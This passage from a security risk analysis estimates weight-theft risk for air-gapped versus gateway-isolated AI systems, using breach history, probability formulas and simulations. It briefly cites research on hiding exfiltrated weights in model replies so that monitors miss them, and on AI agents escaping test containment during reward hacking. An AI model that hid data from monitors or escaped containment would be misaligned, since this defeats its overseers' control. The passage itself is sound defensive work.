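A direct comparison would need many similar systems, some air-gapped and some partially isolated, and the outcome of every serious attack on them. Neither attackers nor victims have much reason to publish this data. *US conducted 231 'offensive cyberoperations'* (2013) reports that US spy services carried out 231 such operations in 2011, mostly against Iran, Russia, China and North Korea. The public knows this figure only because Edward Snowden leaked a classified budget to the Washington Post. The figure does not show how many of the operations succeeded or how many of the targets were isolated.

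Victims also keep breaches quiet. The US government treated the agent.btz infection as classified until Lynn wrote about it almost two years later, and Lynn would not tell Shachtman which intelligence service was responsible. A company that loses valuable data may also fear lawsuits or losing customers.

Some victims never learn that they were breached. Security companies such as ESET discover new malware partly through reports that their products send from customers' computers. Air-gapped computers send no such reports, so malware on them can go unnoticed for longer. ESET recognised the 2019 embassy attack only after finding related tools in 2022.

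Stuxnet shows how isolation can remove evidence. Symantec monitored traffic from infected computers to the attackers' servers and counted about 100,000 infected machines by the end of September 2010, about 60% of them in Iran. On 22 August, reports of new infections in Iran stopped. Symantec thought this was probably because Iran had blocked the connections, not because the malware had stopped spreading.

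This affects the comparison between designs because thefts from a gateway may be easier to detect. The number of thefts the public knows about depends on three things:

known thefts = attempts × chance of success × chance that a success becomes public

Raw counts of breaches can make the safer kind of system look more dangerous. Suppose the record contained 60 thefts from partially isolated systems and six from air-gapped ones. Partial isolation would look ten times as dangerous. But suppose attackers had also made four times as many attempts on partially isolated systems, and the public were five times as likely to hear of a success there. The record would then show 20 times as many thefts from partially isolated systems if attempts succeeded equally often against both. Because it shows only ten times as many, an attempt on a partially isolated system would be half as likely to succeed as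 one on an air-gapped system.

### Why 17 frameworks do not give a success rate

Breach reports almost never include failed attacks, so they don't give the number of attempts needed to turn a count of successes into a probability. A USB drive that nobody plugs in leaves no trace, and a guard who turns away a fake technician may never learn who sent them.

Suppose, generously, that each of the 17 frameworks in ESET's collection represents exactly one successful theft. The table shows the success rate for different numbers of attempts over the 15 years and different shares of successes that became public.

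| Attempts | All successes public | Half public | A quarter public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 34% | 68% |
| 500 | 3.4% | 6.8% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 0.9% | 1.7% | 3.4% |

The highest rate is 80 times the lowest, and ESET's findings are consistent with all of the rates. The assumption of one theft per framework is also doubtful. An attacker can use one framework against many victims, or build one and never steal anything with it. The number of frameworks per group varies too, since GoldenJackal developed two sets of tools in five years.

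Changes in the count over time are just as hard to interpret. Four of the 17 frameworks came to light in the first half of 2020, which SecurityWeek called proof of growing interest in isolated systems. But researchers may have been looking harder, or have learned from earlier cases what to look for.

Even Stuxnet, the best-documented operation, lacks a count of failures. Each copy of Stuxnet recorded every computer it had passed through. Symantec used 3,280 recovered samples to trace 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations. The first infections came between 12 hours and 28 days after the attackers compiled the code, and the average was 19 days.

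These ten successes represent at most eight separate events, because three came from the same USB drive on the same day. The times also cover only the first infection at an outside organisation, not the crossing into the plant. Most importantly, records exist only for copies that spread and were later recovered. If the attackers had tried another 50 organisations without infecting anything, the samples would look the same.

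### Air gaps protect unusual systems

Organisations air-gap the systems that matter most, which are also the ones the strongest attackers want. Breach comparisons can therefore make air gaps look less protective than they are.

Suppose an ordinary attacker succeeds 10% of the time against an air gap and 30% of the time against a gateway, and a top state succeeds 60% and 80% of the time. The air gap is 20 percentage points safer against both. But suppose also that top states make nine out of ten attacks on air-gapped systems and only one out of ten attacks on gateways. The overall success rates are:

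air gap: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%

gateway: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%

Comparing the totals would make the gateway look safer. Sorting the cases by tier of attacker would solve the problem, but the public record rarely allows it. Nakashima's sources disagreed about whether a Russian intelligence service or a criminal group had created agent.btz. ESET could not link GoldenJackal to any particular state.

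Air-gapped systems usually also have guards and vetting, and the protection these provide is attributed to the air gap, which distorts the record in the opposite direction. Comparing one organisation before and after a change in its isolation avoids some of this distortion, because the building and most of the staff stay the same.

The US military made such a change in November 2008, when it banned thumb drives worldwide. New agent.btz infections subsided within a few months, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the ban, because it was not the only measure. The NSA had also found a way to make the worm shut itself down, staff were taking infected computers offline and wiping them, and the military had raised its alert level. According to Shachtman, the command responsible for network defence could not at first find out how many computers it had, so it could not have calculated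 an infection rate.

### Few top-tier operations, and limits on imitating them

Experts disagree about OC5 partly because there are so few cases to learn from. Although the US carried out 231 operations in 2011, most were probably much smaller than an OC5 operation. The leaked budget listed $652 million for a hacking project called GENIE. If that had paid for all 231, the average would have been $2.8 million, which is below the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation and far below OC5's $1 billion. This comparison is rough, because GENIE may not have covered the same operations, and the state's existing tools and staff could make an operation more capable than its budget suggests.

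The few breaches that become public differ in almost every respect. Stuxnet, for example, was sabotage designed for one kind of industrial equipment. A theft of model weights would have a different goal and target, and would probably use different methods. Pooling such cases would increase the sample without making it more relevant.

Tests cannot easily make up for the scarcity of real comparisons, because ordinary red teams may not bribe employees, burgle offices or spend years preparing. Symantec's reconstruction of Stuxnet describes preparation that a lawful four-week test could not reproduce. It suggests that the attackers built a copy of the plant's control equipment to practise on, and that a core team of five to ten programmers may have worked for half a year, with managers and testers on top. They also used digital certificates from two companies close together, and Symantec thought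 that someone might have entered the premises to steal them.

### Ways to get better data

A mock SL5 facility could remove some of these obstacles. Its owner would build a site to the SL5 standard and put a dummy file in place of the weights. With nothing valuable at risk, the owner, staff and suppliers could agree in advance to attacks that would otherwise be crimes. Testers could break into the building, tamper with a delivery or work with an employee who had agreed to play a corrupt insider. The owner could also switch the site between a gateway and an air gap while keeping the same guards, vetting and suppliers, which would allow a comparison that no historical breach provides.

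The facility would still have limits. An employee who agrees to play a traitor can show what a traitor could do, but not how likely a real one is. Testers would lack a state's secret exploits unless an intelligence agency supplied them. Reaching statistical certainty would also be as expensive as it is with ordinary red teams. The facility would be most useful for measuring individual steps, such as how often inspections catch a prepared drive or how long staff take to notice a slow transfer through the gateway.

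A mock facility built to the SL5 Task Force's draft standard could show which requirements work. If it is built soon, developers could still change their plans cheaply.

Developers who evaluate AI models in restricted environments already know how many evaluations they started and how many a model broke out of. They could therefore publish an escape rate, which cannot be calculated from an outside count of incidents. The rate would be more useful if they reported it separately for each type of isolation.

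Sites that inspect carried media could do the same. The US military collected thousands of thumb drives after the agent.btz infection and found malware on many of them, but Nakashima gives no exact figures. If a site checked 5,000 drives and found two carrying malware, the rate would be 0.04% per crossing, or about a 2% chance of at least one infected drive in 52 weekly crossings. Inspectors would miss malware they could not recognise, so 2% would be a minimum for infected drives, but it would include ordinary malware that posed little danger to the weights.

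ESET describes every framework under the same headings, which gives researchers a structure for adding more historical cases. To estimate risk, they would also need to record the type of isolation, the likely tier of attacker, the amount of data that left and the date of entry. The record should include attacks that a defender stopped, which the public record most obviously lacks.

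## Combining the estimates into one range

Because there is so little data on whole attacks, the analyst has to estimate the parts separately and then combine them. The parts might be the chance that an attacker reaches the weights over the network, the chance that staff miss the transfer, and the chance that an employee carries the weights out on a drive. Two formulas turn these estimates into a residual risk, but the result depends heavily on their assumptions.

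### Steps and routes

An attacker has to complete every step of a route, so the analyst multiplies the chances of the steps. For theft over the network:

p_network = P(reaches the weights) × P(transfers them undetected, once there)

The second probability should describe only attackers who have already reached the weights, because they are probably better than average at hiding a transfer. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) ask experts for the chance of each step, assuming the attacker has completed the one before. Multiplying these probabilities is valid even when success at one step makes success at the next more likely.

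Alternative routes work the other way round, because the attacker needs only one. The weights stay safe only if every route fails:

residual risk = 1 − Π(1 − p)

Here p is the chance that the attacker succeeds by one route, and Π means multiplying together (1 − p) for all the routes. The formula assumes that the attacker tries every route and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others.

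### The running example completed

All the inputs below are invented. They describe an OC4 attacker over one year.

| | Connected | Gateway | Air gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the weights over the network | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| Transfers them undetected | 1.00 | 0.394 | |
| Network route as a whole | 0.50 | 0.197 | 0.05 |
| Physical or insider route | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Residual risk | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.335 |

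The 0.394 is the chance that a 92.6-day transfer under the gateway's cap goes unnoticed if the chance of detection is 1% per day. The 0.05 under the air gap allows for a forgotten cable, or for malware that crosses on a drive and brings data back the same way. For the gateway, the combined probability for the two routes is 1 − (1 − 0.197) × (1 − 0.30), or 0.44.

The gateway therefore keeps (0.65 − 0.44) / (0.65 − 0.335), or about 67%, of the air gap's protection, and the risk ratio is 1.31. If the daily chance of detection is 0.1% instead of 1%, the transfer succeeds 91% of the time, the gateway's residual risk rises to 0.62, and the retained share falls to about 10%. The estimate depends heavily on this one poorly known input. Brown and colleagues chose 0.1% because they assumed attackers would adjust their activity to keep detection unlikely, but a developer with good monitoring could defend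 1% just as easily.

The insider route carries the same risk in all three designs, so it cancels out of the share of protection retained. An analyst who put that risk at 0.6 would still get a share of 67%, though the residual risks would be much higher.

The example also assumes that the attacker reaches the weights early in the year. A 92.6-day transfer has to start by about day 272 to finish within the year. If the chance of getting in is spread evenly over time, a 50% chance over the year is only a 40% chance by that day. The share of protection retained then rises from 67% to 76%, or from 10% to 29% with the weaker detection. The rest of this section keeps the simpler assumption.

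### When one cause opens several routes

A single corrupt employee might both carry drives out and help with a network attack. If every successful network theft through the gateway needed an insider who could have carried a drive out anyway, the gateway's residual risk would be 0.30, the risk from the insider route alone. If the two routes never succeeded in the same year, it would be 0.30 + 0.197, or about 0.50. The formula assumes the routes are independent and gives 0.44, so it is usually too pessimistic when alternative routes overlap.

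Overlap between the steps of one route has the opposite effect, lowering the retained share, and it can distort the comparison more. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the attacker controls a remote administrator who can silence the gateway's alarms. The chance of an undetected transfer rises from 39% to 52%, and the retained share falls from 67% to 54%. If the same administrator can also let the attacker in, the share falls to 40%, even if the overall chance of reaching the weights stays at 50%. Multiplying the average chances for the two steps would miss the drop from 54% to 40%.

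*Defense in Depth* (2019) handles this with a dependence factor f, which multiplies the product of the failure probabilities and exceeds 1 when defences tend to fail together. In the administrator example, f is about 1.24. The factor can be far larger when each defence is strong. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, separates out the chance that one cause defeats both barriers:

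P(both fail) = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q1 × q2

q_cc is the chance of the common cause, and q1 and q2 are the remaining chances that each barrier fails by itself. If two barriers each fail 1% of the time and are independent, they fail together 0.01% of the time. Adding a common cause with a 0.5% chance raises that to 0.51%, about 50 times as high. A gateway and a monitoring system that run the same vendor's software could easily share such a cause.

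The other assumption, that the attacker tries every route, also needs checking. Murray and colleagues use a separate rule, CHOICE, for attackers who can attempt only one option. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes a model by Yager in which the attacker picks the action most likely to succeed. Under that rule, the residual risk in the running example is 0.50 without isolation and 0.30 with either the gateway or the air gap, because the attacker switches from the network to the insider once the gateway is installed. The gateway therefore keeps 100% of the air gap's protection. With 0.1% daily detection, the network remains the attacker's better option even with the gateway, which then keeps 22% of the protection.

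*MATRA* (2026), a method for assessing AI agents, also takes the highest likelihood among alternatives, but when several objectives must all succeed, it takes the lowest likelihood instead of multiplying. Taking the lowest is reasonable for its labels of low, moderate and high. With probabilities, the same rule would put the gateway's network route at 0.39 instead of 0.20, which is right only if every attacker who manages the harder step would also manage the easier one.

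### Replacing single numbers with ranges

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the results, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the analyst believes that daily detection lies between 0.1% and 1%, with every doubling in that range equally likely, so a value between 0.1% and 0.2% is as likely as one between 0.2% and 0.4%. The chance of reaching the weights is between 30% and 70% over the network, between 10% and 50% through an insider, and between 1% and 9% through the air gap's leftover network route. These ranges are invented too. The table gives approximate 90% ranges, which leave out the lowest and highest 5% of results.

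| Result | 90% range |
|---|---|
| Residual risk, connected | 47% to 80% |
| Residual risk, gateway | 36% to 72% |
| Residual risk, air gap | 16% to 51% |
| Extra risk from the gateway compared with the air gap | 9 to 38 percentage points |
| Retained share | 11% to 63% |

The middle estimate is that partial isolation retains about 28% of the protection of a full air gap. This is well below the 67% from the first calculation because 1% detection is now the best case.

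The gateway is riskier than the air gap in every run, even though their ranges overlap. Much of the spread comes from the insider route, which is the same in both designs. To keep it the same, each run has to use one insider value for all three designs. If each design drew its own value, the air gap would sometimes get a corrupt technician and the gateway an honest one, and the difference between designs would be partly noise.

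Murray and colleagues draw all the inputs for each run from a single expert, because an expert who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others. If a run mixed answers from different experts, one's pessimism would tend to cancel another's optimism, and the final range would understate how much the experts disagree.

### Finding the input most worth measuring

A simple test is to vary one input across its range while holding the others at their middle values. The middle value for detection is about 0.32% a day.

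| Input moved from low to high | Gateway's residual risk | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| Daily detection, 0.1% to 1% | 62% to 44% | 10% to 67% |
| Reaching the weights over the network, 30% to 70% | 46% to 67% | 31% to 27% |
| Physical or insider route, 10% to 50% | 44% to 69% | 28% throughout |
| Air gap's leftover network route, 1% to 9% | 56% throughout | 26% to 31% |

A developer choosing between the gateway and the air gap should test detection first, because detection accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in the retained share. The insider route matters most for the gateway's absolute risk, so a developer deciding whether the gateway is safe enough at all might do better to study its own staff and drives.

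Varying one input at a time can miss the effects of inputs changing together. A more thorough method compares the whole spread of results before and after holding an input fixed. Murray and colleagues did this with a measure called Borgonovo's delta and found that all four main factors in their models of cybercrime and espionage contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

The estimate also depends on transfer time, which an attacker could shorten by compressing the weights. With 14-fold compression, the gateway would keep only 7% of the air gap's protection, even with a 1% chance of detection each day.

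Measurement is most useful when it could change a decision. If the developer will accept the gateway only when it keeps at least half the air gap's protection, the daily detection rate has to be at least 0.64%, which means catching at least 45% of full-length transfers. The developer needs only enough trials with dummy data to tell whether the rate meets that threshold.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) shows that such trials are feasible. It tests a monitor on streams of model replies that carry stolen data. When the attacker's method of hiding data ignored the random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices), the monitor raised an alarm within the first dozen replies. When the method took the seed into account, detection depended on the transfer rate and the model, and in some settings the typical stream never set off an alarm. The monitor raised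 no false alarms on 1,000 streams without stolen data, while a simpler monitor eventually raised one on nearly all of them.

These results are another reason to doubt a single daily rate, because detection depends heavily on the attacker's method. Attackers also respond to the monitor. In *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (2025), the attacker chooses how long the theft lasts, and the chance of going undetected depends on that choice and the defender's alarm threshold. The analyst should therefore test several transfer rates and use the one that suits the attacker best.

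### Where published models get their inputs

Published models use much the same arithmetic, and their least reliable part is usually the input numbers. Some convert labels into probabilities. For example, *strideSEA* (2025) sets low, moderate and high likelihood at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Three moderate steps in a row then have a combined probability of 12.5%, but if "moderate" really meant 0.6, it would be 21.6%.

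*HAVE* (2026) divides a vulnerability's CVSS score, a standard measure of severity, by 10 to get a probability of exploitation. Because severity is not the same as probability, the paper also tests other conversions by raising the result to different powers. For a score of 5, these give probabilities from 25% to 71%. The probability of completing three such steps then ranges from 1.6% to 35%, a 23-fold difference. The paper reports that its estimates vary much less once its software has checked the actual machines, which is a good reason to check them.

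Other models start from assumed ranges. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) simulates AI agents escaping from a test environment and includes a case with strong network isolation but weak controls elsewhere. It draws isolation strength from distributions that average 0.78 for strong isolation and 0.29 for weak. With 100,000 runs per case, random error in an estimated probability is at most about 0.3 percentage points. More runs can't show whether 0.78 is reasonable, and the estimated value of isolation depends largely on that figure.

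In *Security Friction Quotient for Zero Trust Identity Policy with Empirical Validation*, Youssef (2025) reports even narrower intervals for login policies, including a score of 0.538 for one policy with a 95% interval from 0.535 to 0.540. The effectiveness values behind that score come from public guidance, vendor reports and expert estimates, and the interval does not account for uncertainty in those values. If a control stops 70% of attacks instead of 90%, the remaining risk triples.

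More fundamentally, Youssef states that lower residual risk reduces the score, but the formula adds one minus the residual risk, so lower risk raises the score. The narrow interval does not reflect this inconsistency.

*BRIDG-ICS* (Nandiya, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the method used here. It multiplies probabilities along a path through a factory network and uses the formula 1 − Π(1 − p) when one link has several vulnerabilities. It estimates the strength of the controls from synthetic logs generated to represent both normal and secured operation, so the data already contained some of the improvement in the model's results.

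The simulations' rules for combining controls also affect the estimates. Control strength is the product of four factors, so a link that scores 0.9 on each has a strength of only 0.66. The secured simulations omit links with a risk weight below 0.05. For the most critical assets, that weight equals the chance of exploitation, so 20 independent links at 4% each would all be omitted, even though together they would give an attacker a 56% chance of getting through at least one.

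In their table of residual risk, ten of the 11 assets have the same score, 7.8, after the controls. That suggests the model's settings determined the result more than the assets did. The column labeled as percentage reduction shows the percentage of the score that remains. One asset's score falls from 152.9 to 7.8, which is a 95% reduction, but the table lists it as 5%. The table also lists a 100% reduction for an asset whose score doesn't change.

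Expert judgement is a better source when the study describes it openly. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026) draws its distributions from published literature and seven junior analysts, so readers can at least judge how far to trust them. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part, and they gave estimates for only one of the study's nine attack scenarios. The estimates for the other eight came from a language model playing five different experts.

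For the scenario that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human estimates implied much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

The OC5 espionage scenario shows how the shape of a range can affect the result. In the model, access to current AI lowered the risk from these attackers. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would get in the way, and partly to ranges that were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline, which lowered the average. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

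More elaborate methods have the same problem. *Network Risk Estimation* (Bayer, Maluf and Aazhang, 2025) presents a method for calculating how risk spreads between machines, but the method starts from whatever risk measurements the network's owner supplies. Attack data are also scarce in spacecraft security, where *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (Ear, 2025) describes "notional" risk scores that their developers offer as a starting point for users to adjust. Labeling invented inputs this way reduces the harm they do.

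### Reporting and reviewing the estimate

A useful report includes a table for each attacker tier, like the one from the simulation, with the three residual risks beside the retained share. It specifies the asset, the harm and the period, and gives the source of every input, whether a test, an expert or a guess. If experts fall into opposing camps, the report gives a separate range for each camp.

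The report should also give the cost of the connectivity lost to the air gap. In the single-number example, moving from the gateway to the air gap cuts the residual risk by about 10 percentage points. If losing the weights would cost $1 billion, that reduction is worth about $103 million a year. A developer that would lose more than this in revenue and research time should keep the gateway. With 0.1% detection, the same change is worth $284 million a year. Better monitoring might be cheaper than either option, but *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* finds that too much inspection can cost more than the losses it prevents.

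Some events should force a new estimate before the year is out:

- The developer raises the cap, adds a gateway or makes another copy of the weights.
- Someone demonstrates stronger compression or a faster way to hide data in replies.
- A new AI model does much better in attack tests.
- A breach, a failed detection trial or a suspicious employee contradicts one of the inputs.

A numerical trigger can also help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests tying action to a percentile of the simulated results. In the running example, the developer might agree in advance to disconnect the gateway if the 95th percentile of its risk rises from its current 72% to above 80%.

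Reviewers don't need to rerun the simulation to find the worst mistakes. They can look for these signs:

- The report gives one percentage for all attackers, such as "the gateway keeps 70% of the protection".
- It gives the retained share without the residual risks.
- The share exceeds 100%. In the running example, 10% daily detection gives 111%, because the calculation leaves the air gap's forgotten cables and infected drives out of the gateway design.
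- A control gets credit against routes that it doesn't touch. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) avoids this by matching each control to the kinds of attack it can affect. An outbound cap should get no credit against an employee with a drive.
- The total covers only one kind of route. An analyst who borrows the model from Rinberg and colleagues, for example, has to add physical theft and developers' laptops separately.
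- The range reflects only the number of simulation runs, and the inputs are single values.
- Nobody can say where the detection rate came from. A reviewer with time for only one check should replace it with a tenth of its value and see whether the recommendation survives.
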